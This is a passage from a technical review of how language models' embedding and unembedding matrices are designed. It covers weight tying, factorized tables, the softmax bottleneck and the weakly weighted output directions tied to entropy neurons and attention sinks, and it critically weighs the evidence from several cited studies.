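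Part of the problem is the comparison method. At step 1,000, it allowed only rotations, and two random tables of OLMo's size would reach an average cosine of about 0.17 after the best rotation. The cosines with the untied input table at that step are 0.172 and 0.173. The untied input table was still so close to random that a tied table could not meaningfully resemble it. The problem was only slightly smaller at step 10,000.

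The two measurements also weight tokens differently. The overall size of the input gradient depends heavily on common tokens, while the average cosine counts every token equally, including the many rare ones. A rare token's row gets no input gradient in most batches, so multiplying the input gradient by five has no effect on that row in those batches. For most rows, the steadiness of the output gradient may therefore affect the outcome more than its size does.

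Lagzian and colleagues ran a more drastic test on a tied model. They trained the shared table on one of the two gradients and discarded the other. The validation loss was 3.7634 with only the output gradient, compared with 3.7395 with both, and it was much worse with only the input gradient. So the rest of the network can work almost as well with input vectors trained only on the output gradient. This seems to me better evidence than the scaling experiment that the output role dominates, though the model was small and the run was short.

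They also found that the two gradients were almost perpendicular, so a small step along one has little effect on the other role. This seems to conflict with Lopardo and colleagues' view that tying is close to a zero-sum trade-off, in which any move towards one role is a move away from the other. But two unrelated vectors with tens of millions of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the finding is weak evidence against that view. Small steps could also add up to a conflict over a long training run.

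### A different result in BERT-style models

The main contrary evidence comes from an older paper, *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models*. Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) trained tied and untied versions of multilingual BERT, a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. They tested the tables on word similarity, as Press and Wolf had, but found that the shared table performed more like the input table. On a test of rare words, for example, the shared table scored 25.0, the untied input table 24.0 and the untied output table 12.2.

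Chung and colleagues suggest that depth explains the difference, since a large transformer changes its representations much more between input and output than a two-layer LSTM does. Depth can't be the full explanation, because the models that Lopardo and colleagues studied are deeper still. The training task may matter more. A masked language model computes its loss only at the masked positions, while the input gradient reaches the tokens at every position, so the balance between input and output gradients could be quite different.

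The two studies may also be compatible, since a shared table could do well on word similarity tests and still have the overall geometry of an output table. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models.

Lopardo and colleagues cite Chung and colleagues as evidence that tying can harm performance, but separating the tables alone had a small effect. The average score on six multilingual tasks rose from 62.3 to 62.7, and two of the tasks got slightly worse. Chung and colleagues themselves say that the change did not greatly affect performance.

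Giving the two tables different sizes, which tying rules out, helped much more. BERT-style models usually discard the output table after pretraining, so a large one doesn't make the final model larger. With input vectors of 128 numbers, widening the output vectors from 128 to 768 and then 3,072 raised the average score from 56.6 to 60.2 and 61.8. As the output vectors widened, they matched human judgments of similarity steadily less well, while the model got better at filling in words. This suggests that an output table captures similarity between words less well when it has room to specialize.

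Chung and colleagues got the biggest improvement by moving parameters out of the input table. They cut the input vectors from 768 numbers to 128 and used the freed parameters to add 11 layers. The average score rose to 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a tied model that had about as many parameters after pretraining. This is a good reason to untie the embeddings in multilingual BERT, where the table held about half of all the parameters. It doesn't apply directly to a model that generates text, because that model has to keep its output table.

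### Whether output dominance is a cost

If the shared matrix mainly serves the output role, the first layers have to work with vectors that suit a different purpose. Lopardo and colleagues think this makes the early layers less effective. Their main evidence is that the final prediction is harder to recover from the early states of tied models, though they acknowledge that later layers may compensate. A more direct test is to train the same model with and without tying and compare the losses, but such tests are rare. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) remarks that much pretraining research includes few or no experiments with tying.

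Batley and Saha (2026), in *Leviathan*, ran one of the few. They trained a tied model with 407 million parameters and an untied one with 611 million, using the same layers, data order and settings. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, did the same with two smaller models. The table gives the validation loss in nats, where lower is better:

| Runs | Training tokens | Tied | Untied | Untied minus tied |
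|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 142M | 5.7B | 2.874 | 2.882 | +0.009 |
| Luo and colleagues, 330M | 13B | 2.643 | 2.646 | +0.003 |
| Batley and Saha, 407M | 8.4B | 2.784 | 2.801 | +0.017 |

The untied model was slightly worse each time, despite having more parameters, but the differences are so small that I consider the two models equal. When Luo and colleagues trained the 142M tied model twice, the two runs differed by 0.008, about as much as the tied and untied models did.

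Results are similar in larger models. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training small models, a tied model with 1.2 billion parameters roughly matched an untied one with 1.46 billion and the same number of layers. When Hugging Face cut the untied model from 16 to 12 layers to reduce it to 1.2 billion parameters, the 12-layer version did worse than both.

One recent result points strongly the other way. In *SLlama*, Omolaoye, Owoyele and de Melo (2025) trained tiny models on 10 million tokens and tested their grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is correct. The tied model scored 56.0% and the untied one 91.9%. I don't believe this is an effect of tying. The untied model had nearly twice as many parameters. More worryingly, nine variants with different architectures all scored exactly 91.94%, and their scores on a supplementary test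 were also identical. Different networks don't make exactly the same number of mistakes on a test of that length, so a fault in the evaluation is much more likely. The score is also about ten points higher than the one the paper reports for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model over a thousand times larger.

Tying doesn't seem to make small models worse overall, but the compromise may still do some harm that is offset by a problem with untying. A separate input table depends entirely on the sparse input gradient, so its rows for rare tokens stay close to random for a long time. In a tied model, the output gradient also trains those rows, although it trains them for the output role. In Batley and Saha's runs, the untied model was 0.178 nats behind early in training and only 0.017 behind at the end, which fits this account.

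The paper's main proposal, Leviathan, gives more direct evidence that the compromise hurts performance. It has a separate output table but no input table. A small network computes each input vector from a few pieces of the token's index number. Many tokens share each piece, so a rare token's vector improves when training updates the pieces it shares with other tokens. Leviathan reached a loss of 2.724, compared with 2.784 for the tied model, and used under 0.5% more parameters. The gain was concentrated in rare tokens. Perplexity fell by 81% for tokens that make up less than one in ten million of the training text, and by less than 3% for the most common ones. The network also builds in an assumption about which tokens should have similar vectors, so not all of the gain comes from separating the two roles.

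Luo and colleagues improved on both tying and untying in another way. Their model has two tables, A and B. It uses their average for input, computes a separate softmax from each for output, and mixes the two sets of probabilities. Each table therefore gets both kinds of gradient. In a matched set of runs at 142M parameters they separated the effects:

| Input | Output | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
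| A | A | 0 |
| Average of A and B | A | −0.007 |
| A | Mixture of A and B | +0.007 |
| Average of A and B | Mixture of A and B | −0.020 |

The second row is a partly untied model, because B affects only the input. It did a little better than full tying, whereas the fully untied model in a companion run with the same settings was 0.006 worse. Loosening the tie on the input side seems to help as long as the output gradient still partly trains the input vectors. These are single runs, though, and the smaller differences are within ordinary variation.

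Lopardo and colleagues recommend untying whenever the parameter budget permits. None of these runs tests that properly, because the models in the table above were trained on only 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while released models of a similar size are often trained on more than a thousand. The untied model's deficit was still shrinking when Batley and Saha stopped training, so it might disappear or reverse in a long enough run.

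In models with around a billion parameters or fewer, extra parameters seem to be better used for more layers. Hugging Face kept tied embeddings in its 3B model for that reason. In Luo and colleagues' tests on a tied 330M model, adding four layers lowered the loss by 0.017, while untying the embeddings raised it by 0.003 and their own two-table design lowered it by only 0.010.

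## Factorized embeddings and low-rank output layers

Tying removes one of the two vocabulary tables, while factorization can remove most of the parameters in both. But factorizing the input embedding limits how many directions of the residual stream the token embeddings can span, and factorizing the output layer limits how many directions can affect the predictions. Factorizing the output also tightens the softmax bottleneck, which exists even with a full-size output matrix.

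### Two thin matrices in place of one

In W_E = AB, A holds a short vector of r numbers for each token, and B maps it to the d numbers of the residual stream. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000. With d = 768 and r = 128, the sizes are

full table: 30,000 × 768 = 23.0 million

factorized table: 30,000 × 128 + 128 × 768 = 3.9 million

Nearly all of the 3.9 million parameters are in A, whose size doesn't depend on d, so a factorized model can widen its residual stream with few extra parameters. The largest ALBERT has d = 4,096 and still uses r = 128. Its factorized table has 4.4 million parameters, where a full one would have 122.9 million. Lan and colleagues justify making the embeddings narrower than the stream on the grounds that embeddings represent tokens without context, while the layers above represent tokens in context.

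A and B are not unique, because for any invertible r × r matrix C, the pair AC and C⁻¹B gives the same embedding table. Cosines between the short vectors in A can therefore be misleading. Two tokens with perpendicular rows in A can enter the residual stream pointing in nearly the same direction if the corresponding rows of B are nearly parallel. Any study of a factorized model's embeddings should use the product AB.

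Factorization also changes how training updates the embedding table. If a token is missing from a batch, its row of A still gets no input gradient, but every token in the batch contributes to the gradient of B, and a change in B moves all V token vectors.

### What a factorized input restricts

In the toy model with d = 2, a factorization with r = 1 and B = (1, 2) would make every token enter the stream as a multiple of (1, 2). With r = 128 and d = 768, 640 directions of the stream contain no information about the token when it enters.

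Attention heads and MLPs can write in any direction, so the first layer can already fill the directions that a factorized embedding leaves empty. An MLP is also nonlinear, so it can spread tokens that start in 128 dimensions over all 768. GPT-2 Small's first MLP builds a new embedding for each token even though the model has a full-size embedding table. The restriction on input embeddings is therefore probably mild, which fits Chung and colleagues' success in narrowing the input embeddings of multilingual BERT and adding layers instead.

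ALBERT itself departs slightly from the formula. In Hugging Face's code, the model sums the token, position and segment vectors at the narrow width, applies LayerNorm, then maps the result to the wide stream and adds a constant vector. The constant shifts the subspace away from the origin. LayerNorm also removes one dimension by subtracting the average, leaving 127 dimensions.

Shravan's Kronecker Embeddings keep the product of two matrices but replace A with a fixed code computed from each token's bytes. Training adjusts only B. Tokens with similar spellings start with similar vectors, whereas in ALBERT the starting vectors are unrelated.

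### What a factorized output restricts

A factorized output matrix is W_U = PQ, where P has d rows and r columns and Q has r rows and V columns. The model first reduces the final state h to the r numbers hP, and the logits depend only on those. If h moves in any of the d − r directions perpendicular to the columns of P, no logit changes.

In the toy model, let P be the column (2, 1) and let Q be the row (−0.5, 0, 1, 0.5), with entries for "the", "cat", "sat" and "mat". The final state h = (1.4, 0.2) gives hP = 3 and logits of −1.5, 0, 3 and 1.5. The state h = (1, 1) points in a different direction but gives the same logits, because its hP is also 3.

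These invisible directions can still affect the prediction through the final normalization. Before normalization, the toy stream was (7, 1), with a root mean square of 5. Suppose a layer adds (8, −16), which is perpendicular to (2, 1). The stream becomes (15, −15), with a root mean square of 15, and hP falls from 3 to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probability of "sat" drops from 78% to 46%. With RMSNorm, a model with a factorized output can therefore use the invisible directions to adjust its confidence, but not to change which token ranks first. Its layers can also use them as working space, since attention heads and MLPs can read directions that don't affect W_U's output.

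The gradient for h is a weighted sum of the columns of W_U, which are all linear combinations of the r columns of P. The gradient is therefore also confined to the span of those r columns, and has no component in the directions that don't affect the logits.

### Factorizing one side, both sides, or sharing the factors

With V = 30,000, d = 768 and r = 128, the possible designs compare as follows:

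| Design | Numbers stored | Dimensions tokens enter through | Directions of h that reach the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tables, untied | 46.1M | 768 | 768 |
| Full table, tied | 23.0M | 768 | 768 |
| Factorized input, full output | 27.0M | 128 | 768 |
| Full input, factorized output | 27.0M | 768 | 128 |
| Both factorized, nothing shared | 7.9M | 128 | 128 |
| Both factorized, A shared | 4.0M | 128 | 128 |
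| Both factorized, A and B shared | 3.9M | 128 | the same 128 |

Factorizing only the input or output table requires untying the two, so it uses more parameters than a plain tied table. It makes most sense for models like BERT, which usually discard the output table after pretraining.

If a model shares both factors, W_U = (AB)ᵀ. The tokens then enter in exactly the subspace that the output reads, and the direct path from input to output is still symmetric. If the model shares only A and has separate projections B_in and B_out, the direct score of token j after token i is

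a_i B_in B_outᵀ a_jᵀ

where a_i and a_j are rows of A. The r × r matrix in the middle doesn't have to be symmetric, so it can do the job of the linear map M that repairs a tied model without layers. In this example the second projection costs fewer than 100,000 numbers.

In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_tf_albert*, ALBERT computes the logits by multiplying a state of the narrow embedding width by the same token embedding table that the input uses.

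Factorizing the embedding table predates ALBERT. Yu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2017), in *An Embedded Deep Learning based Word Prediction*, built a recurrent model for Samsung's phone keyboard with one shared embedding table and separate projections for input and output. Sharing the table shrank the model from 56.8 to 33.9 megabytes and slightly improved perplexity, from 55.8 to 55.1. They then replaced the shared table with a low-rank product, which shrank the model to 14.8 megabytes but raised perplexity to 59.8, even after retraining.

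### The softmax bottleneck as a limit on predictions

If the final states for many contexts are the rows of a matrix H, their logits are HW_U, which has rank at most d. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by one. If the true log-probabilities of a language form a matrix of rank above d + 1, no setting of the weights can reproduce them exactly. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) credits this argument to a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. With a factorized output layer of inner dimension r, the limit is r + 1.

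This limit can prevent a model from ranking the plausible next tokens highest. Suppose four tokens have these output columns in two dimensions: "east" (1, 0), "north" (0, 1), "west" (−1, 0) and "south" (0, −1). A train on an east–west railway is heading either "east" or "west", so both tokens should have higher logits than "north" and "south". But the logits of "east" and "west" always sum to zero, as do those of "north" and "south", so no final state can put both "east" and "west" above the other two. A different arrangement of the columns could fix this case, but in two dimensions every arrangement of four columns leaves some other set of tokens that no final state can rank highest.

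The limit does not stop a model from getting the top token right. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary size. Place all the columns at different points on a circle and let h point at the column of the most likely token. When h has length zero, every token has probability 1/V. As h grows, the probability of the chosen token rises towards 1, so some length gives exactly the right value. (A real model's final normalization fixes the length of h, but a third dimension that W_U ignores can absorb the excess.)

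The limit on expressivity affects only the probabilities of tokens other than the top one. Godey and Artzi also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends the argument from the top token to a set of the most likely ones. The limit therefore looks minor at ordinary widths, but it could be serious at an output rank of 32.

### The softmax bottleneck as a limit on gradients

The other claim about the bottleneck is that it loses part of the error signal during training. The error in the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct token, so it has V numbers. Backpropagation uses W_U to map this error to the gradient for h, which has only d numbers. Many different errors therefore produce the same gradient, and some produce no gradient for h at all.

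The railway example is the extreme case. Suppose h is zero, so each of the four tokens has probability 0.25, while the data contain only "east" and "west", equally often. The average error is −0.25 for "east" and "west" and +0.25 for "north" and "south". Multiplying each column by its error and adding the results gives (0, 0), so h gets no signal to change even though the prediction is badly wrong.

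Godey and Artzi prove that in realistic data the errors over many contexts span nearly V dimensions, while one small training step can change the logits in at most 2d dimensions. There is therefore always some error that the step can't correct. Output layers that combine several softmaxes can represent more distributions, but they have the same problem because their gradient still passes through the d components of h.

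Godey and Artzi split the logit gradients of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models into a part that W_U passes back and a part that it cancels. The cancelled part had 95–99% of the full gradient's norm (its length), and they conclude that 95–99% of the supervision signal is lost.

That conclusion is too strong. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. If the cancelled part has 95% of the full gradient's length, the surviving part has 31%, and if it has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. This agrees with the reported cosines of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the full gradient and the surviving part.

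The dimensions alone also explain much of the loss. A random d-dimensional subspace would preserve about √(d/V) of a vector's length, which is 0.20 for Pythia-1B and 0.12 for the smallest GPT-2. Trained output matrices seem to preserve about as much as random ones. They could in principle preserve more, since fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions captured 70% of the gradient in Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions. But W_U must also predict tokens well, and the best directions for passing back errors may not be good for that.

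The cancelled part of the gradient corresponds to changes in the logits that h can't produce. In the railway example, no change to h would improve the prediction, so a zero gradient is correct. Only changing the columns of W_U would help, and the gradient for W_U uses all V components of the error, each multiplied by h. A large loss of gradient norm therefore shows that h has little control over the logits, but it doesn't show that the layers below are missing information they could have used.

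A further test by Godey and Artzi seems to support their reading. They moved the logits of trained models by the same amount either along the full error or along the direction that a step in h would produce. Moving along the full error reduced the loss orders of magnitude more efficiently. But moving every logit freely amounts to memorizing the answers for that batch of 1,024 tokens, which no model with shared weights could do in one step. Godey and Artzi also tried three ways of preserving more of the gradient, and all three slowed training.

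### Training with a narrower output

Godey and Artzi's main experiment is more informative than the norms. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on about 11 billion tokens. Every model had the same six layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 49,152 and untied embeddings. Only the rank of the output matrix differed. The average below covers six multiple-choice benchmarks, and LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, with lower perplexity being better:

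| Output rank | Numbers in the output matrix | Average score | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.7M | 42.0 | 406.6 |
| 64 | 3.4M | 45.2 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 6.8M | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| 256 | 13.6M | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 27.3M | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 54.5M | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 109.1M | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | about 200M | 50.8 | 37.3 |

The full-rank model needed only 700 million tokens to match the rank-32 model's final loss, which is the basis for the paper's figure of 16-fold faster convergence. But a rank of 32 is extremely low, and most of the performance penalty disappears by rank 1,024, a quarter of the full width. Between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, the benchmark gap is 0.55 points by the weighted average that Godey and Artzi stress and 0.26 by the plain average. After 5 billion tokens, the rank-2,048 model was slightly ahead. Validation losses do show a consistent gap between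 ranks, up to the full 4,096.

The models also differ in size, from 1.8 to 2.0 billion parameters. Godey and Artzi acknowledge this and argue that the performance gaps are much larger than the size difference would predict. Their argument is convincing at low ranks, where adding 12 million parameters, less than 1% of the model, raised the average score by 7 points. It is less convincing at high ranks, where increasing the rank from 1,024 to 4,096 added nearly 150 million parameters and raised the score by 0.4 points. A better control would have added the same number of parameters to the transformer layers instead.

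A bigger problem is that a low-rank output layer limits both expressivity and gradients, so the rank-32 model might do badly because it can't represent good predictions, because it gets poor gradients, or both. All eight models also used the same learning rate, which may suit a single matrix better than a product of two. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow output layer hurts performance, but it can't identify the cause.

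### A language of repeated symbols

Godey and Artzi designed another experiment to separate the two causes. In their artificial language, each text is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. Their proof about the top token implies that a transformer is more than expressive enough for this language. They trained a transformer with d = 576 and 106 million non-embedding parameters on versions of the language with 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. A sample from the model trained with 16,384 symbols repeated its first symbol perfectly, but the model trained with 131,072 kept switching symbols, and no learning rate they tried made it learn the language properly.

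Expressivity can't explain the failure, but either gradient compression or a shortage of texts per symbol could. Each run had about 640,000 texts of 64 symbols, which gives about 625 texts for each symbol in the smallest vocabulary and about five in the largest. Godey and Artzi point out that each symbol in the largest vocabulary still occurs about 300 times, but those occurrences are confined to about five texts, each of which repeats a single symbol. A fair test would keep the vocabulary and data the same and vary only d.

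The result for tied embeddings is also hard to explain by compression alone. In a tied model, the direct path already tends to give the highest score to a repeat of the current token, which is what this language requires, yet tying made no strong difference. Something in training must be leading the model away from an easy solution, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

### Where factorization costs little

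Models that factorize both sides have often done well, but mostly on tasks that don't test the output layer. Lan and colleagues varied the embedding width of an ALBERT with d = 768, once with separate weights in each layer and once with all layers sharing the same weights. The scores are averages over five language-understanding benchmarks:

| Embedding width | Separate layers | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|
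| 64 | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| 128 | 81.7 | 80.1 |
| 256 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| 768 | 82.3 | 79.8 |

An embedding width of 128 lowered the average score by 0.6 points and saved 19 million of 108 million parameters when layers were separate, but didn't lower the score when layers were shared. *MiniALBERT* (Nouriborji, Rohanian and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for small models with shared layers trained to imitate BERT, which averaged 79.9, 79.8 and 79.7 on a similar set of tasks at widths of 128, 312 and 768. But both teams fine-tuned their models to classify texts or find answers in them, which doesn't use the vocabulary output, so these scores don't measure how much a narrow output hurts next-word prediction.

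A 2026 study of models that do predict the next word is more relevant. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models on just 10 million words, repeated ten times. Their recursive models run a single block of weights again and again instead of having separate layers. They factorized the input and the output separately, with nothing shared. The scores average a grammar test, a test of knowledge about concepts, and LAMBADA:

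| Recursive model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| d = 640, r = 192 | 27.6M | 46.2 |
| d = 640, full tables | 56.7M | 44.9 |
| d = 384, full tables | 30.5M | 44.1 |

The factorized model beat both a wider-table version with twice the parameters and a narrower model of about its own size, but these comparisons used single runs. Over three runs, the factorized model averaged 45.8, which would reduce its lead over the larger model from 1.3 to about 0.9 points. Gülbahar and colleagues averaged three runs for each setting in ordinary transformers with d = 384, where r = 192 scored 45.1 and full tables scored 44.9, practically a tie.

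This is consistent with Godey and Artzi. With so little text, a large model overfits, and smaller tables limit how much it can memorize. With 11 billion tokens, overfitting is hardly a concern, so the restriction mostly hurts performance. In both studies, the first ability to suffer is picking one word out of the whole vocabulary, which LAMBADA requires. When Gülbahar and colleagues cut r to 64 in the ordinary transformer, it got its best grammar score, but its LAMBADA accuracy fell from 12.9% to 9.8%. Low-rank outputs also did the most damage on LAMBADA in the larger models.

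### Geometry derived from algebra, and how to test it

None of these studies compares anisotropy or logit lens accuracy between a factorized model and an otherwise identical full-size one. The consequences for the residual stream follow from the algebra, but how trained models behave within those limits is still an open question.

Factorization caps the effective rank of the token vectors at r, but it doesn't force them to point the same way. Random vectors have an average cosine of zero in both 128 and 768 dimensions, though individual cosines vary more in 128, with a typical size of about 0.09 compared with 0.04 in 768.

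In a model whose W_U has rank 128, a logit lens uses the same 128 directions of the residual stream at every layer. It will miss a prediction that a middle layer represents in other directions. A tuned lens could still find that prediction, because its trained map can move information into the directions that W_U uses.

The closest measurements of how factorized embeddings affect the residual stream have other explanations or concern other kinds of vectors. Lan and colleagues found that the state changes much more smoothly from layer to layer in ALBERT than in BERT, but they attribute this to ALBERT's shared layer weights. Gülbahar and colleagues used the output layer of one recursive model to read its intermediate predictions, but that model had full, unfactorized embedding tables.

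Giudice and Russo Russo (2026), in *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression*, measured geometry directly in word vectors, without a transformer. Compressing 50-dimensional vectors to rank 25 lowered their accuracy on word analogies from about 21% to 10%. Replacing B with a nonlinear map that had almost the same number of parameters gave an accuracy of about 15%, so the short vectors still contained information that a linear map couldn't recover. A transformer's first MLP is also nonlinear and might recover some of that information.

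*Steerling*, the interpretable model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), builds its predictions partly from vectors for individual concepts. Factorizing its largest concept table to rank 256 made the table about 15 times smaller without hurting the model's capabilities. But the contribution of the concepts fell from about 0.90 to 0.80 because the model relied more on a leftover component outside them, a change that benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

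Meta's OPT-350M is an obvious public model to test. Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json* lists token vectors of 512 numbers and a stream of 1,024, and Hugging Face's documentation uses the model as its example of narrowed embeddings. At most 512 independent directions in its final state can affect the logits. But vLLM, a program for running language models, adds OPT's position vectors at the full width, so the stream doesn't start out in a 512-dimensional subspace. OPT-350M also normalizes the stream after each addition, whereas OPT models by default normalize before each layer, so comparing it with other OPT models would mix the effects of factorization and normalization.

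Godey and Artzi's eight models would make a much cleaner test, since they share their layers and training data and differ only in output rank. The researchers have promised to release the checkpoints. Running a logit lens and a tuned lens on all eight would show whether the gap between the two lenses grows as the output rank falls.

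## Which directions in the residual stream affect the logits

A factorized output layer completely discards some directions of the final state. A full-size unembedding matrix normally uses all of them, but gives some much less weight than others. These low-weight directions can still change how confident a model is, and sometimes which token it ranks first. In a tied model, the layers write heavily to these directions, though token embeddings tend to be small along them.

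### Sorting directions by their effect

The singular value decomposition splits W_U into d simple pieces:

W_U = σ_1 v_1 a_1ᵀ + … + σ_d v_d a_dᵀ

The v_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, each a direction in the space of the final state. Each a_i is also a unit vector, with one entry for each of the V tokens. Moving the state one unit along v_i adds σ_i a_i to the logits, so the logit vector moves a distance of σ_i.

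Part of that movement may be a shift common to all tokens, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Researchers usually remove it by subtracting the average column of W_U from every column. They also fold the learned gains of the final normalization into W_U.

Suppose three tokens could follow "The soup is":

| Token | Column of W_U | Column minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 5.01) | (2, 0.01) |
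| warm | (0, 4.98) | (0, −0.02) |
| cold | (−2, 5.01) | (−2, 0.01) |

The singular directions are the two coordinate axes. In the original matrix, the second axis has a larger singular value than the first (8.66 compared with 2.83), almost entirely because W_U maps it to a shift of nearly the same amount in every logit. Subtracting the average column removes this common shift, which leaves the first value unchanged but cuts the second to 0.02. The second axis therefore has little effect on the differences between logits.

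When h = (1, 0), "hot" has a probability of 87%. Moving h to (1, 1) raises every logit by about 5 and leaves the probability at 87%. Moving it the same distance to (0, 0) instead lowers the probability to 33%.

A shift shared by all logits can still matter in training. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), an ordinary model's average logit and loss both diverged at high learning rates. Centring the output matrix kept the average logit at zero.

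The smallest singular values of the unembedding matrix differ a lot between models. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that GPT-2 Small's singular values drop close to zero around number 755 of 768. Most newer measurements show no such drop. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. In the lowest 5% of directions, the average squared singular value was 31–41% of the overall average. Only the Qwen models had any singular values near zero, with two or three each.

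The shape of W_U's spectrum also depends on training settings. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and found that larger batches raised the effective rank of W_U, while weaker weight decay lowered it. Models of the same size with nearly the same loss could differ in effective rank by a factor of two. A difference in spectrum between a tied and an untied model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of tying unless their training settings match.

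### Changing confidence through the normalization

Weakly read directions can change a model's confidence through the final normalization, as can directions that a factorized output can't read. Suppose the residual stream in the soup example is (2, 2), so that h = (1, 1) and "hot" has a probability of 87%. If a layer adds (0, 12), the root mean square rises from 2 to 10, h becomes (0.2, 1.4), and the probability of "hot" falls to 48%. Dividing by 2 instead would have given 89%, so the drop comes entirely from the larger divisor.

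Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that affect the loss largely by changing the normalization's divisor. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output weights but very little direct effect on the logits. This was odd because weight decay penalizes large weights that do nothing useful. Stolfo and colleagues picked six of these "entropy neurons" and 100 random neurons from the same layer. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this while holding the divisor constant. Holding it constant made the entropy neurons' effect much smaller but made no significant difference for the random neurons. The six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions below the cliff in GPT-2's spectrum.

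One of these neurons seems to limit overconfidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens repeated twice, which made the second half easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

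The same kind of neuron appears in other models, though the normalization accounts for less of its effect in some of them:

| Model | Embeddings | Share of effect through the normalization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Tied | About 80% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Untied | About 80% |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 30–40% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | Untied | 30–40% |

Tying doesn't explain the difference, since each level includes a tied and an untied model. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may contribute. In a comparison of just two models, the version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower singular values than the one trained without it, especially among the ten or so smallest.

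Later work supports the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalization from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them. The neurons kept their large weights and their small direct effect on the logits, but Xu reports that switching them off no longer changed the loss. This is strong evidence that the neurons were useful because of the normalization.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for something similar in Gemma 2 2B, which has tied embeddings. A sparse autoencoder breaks each state into a few active directions, called latents, from a large learned set. A few latents aligned with the most weakly read directions. Some of these changed the entropy far more than random directions did, apparently through the normalization. Others had almost no effect on it, so controlling confidence can't be the only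 use of this part of the stream. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons also help determine whether a model copies from its context or relies on what it learned in training.

### Attention sinks

The weakly read directions also seemed like a good place to store information that later layers need but the next prediction doesn't. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) set out to test this in the LLaMA 2 models but found something else.

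Cancedda sorted the singular directions of W_U into 20 equal bands, called the lowest band "dark", and removed bands from the residual stream after one layer at a time. On 405 English prompts, removing the dark band after an early layer of the 13B model hurt predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions.

The main reason was the attention sink. Each head's attention weights must sum to one, so when a head has nothing useful to copy, the weight must go somewhere harmless, usually to the first token. In the 13B model, an early MLP marks this token by writing a very large vector to its residual stream, almost entirely in the dark band. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it.

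Two further experiments support this explanation. When Cancedda swapped the dark parts of states between different texts, the special damage disappeared. This swap leaves the first token unchanged because it is the same in every text. The damage came back when Cancedda removed the dark band from the first token alone. So the band seems mainly to support attention sinks in these models, although the experiments don't rule out smaller roles.

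Cancedda also found that the model could do without many other directions as long as it kept the dark band. Removing the next 25% of directions above the band, after layer 12, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda describes this as low, but it is a 31% increase in perplexity, so removing these directions noticeably worsens the model's predictions.

### Small logit changes that change the prediction

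Xu's results show that weakly read directions can also affect predictions without acting through the normalization. A singular value measures how far the logits move overall, counting every token in the vocabulary equally, but a prediction usually depends on a few likely tokens.

In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" are a model's two leading candidates for the next token after "She poured the milk into the". Suppose each has a probability of 50%. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 increases the probability of "cup" to 73%. The same logit changes for two tokens that each have a one-in-a-million probability would barely change the prediction.

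For a small change, where token j's logit moves by δ_j, the two measures are

distance² = (1/V) Σ (δ_j − δ_k)²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ p_j p_k (δ_j − δ_k)²

with both sums over all pairs of tokens, the common shift left out, and the prediction change measured by KL divergence. The first gives every pair the same weight, while the second gives almost all the weight to pairs of likely tokens.

Xu tested the difference on 1,024 web documents per model. In each final state, Xu replaced the component in the lowest 5% of directions with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions, and kept the normalization's divisor fixed in both cases.

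The weakly read directions moved the logits much less than random directions did, with only 9–29% of the squared distance, but changed the predictions several times as much on average. The top token changed in 25–48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10–29% for random directions. But the typical document showed almost no extra loss, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the total extra loss.

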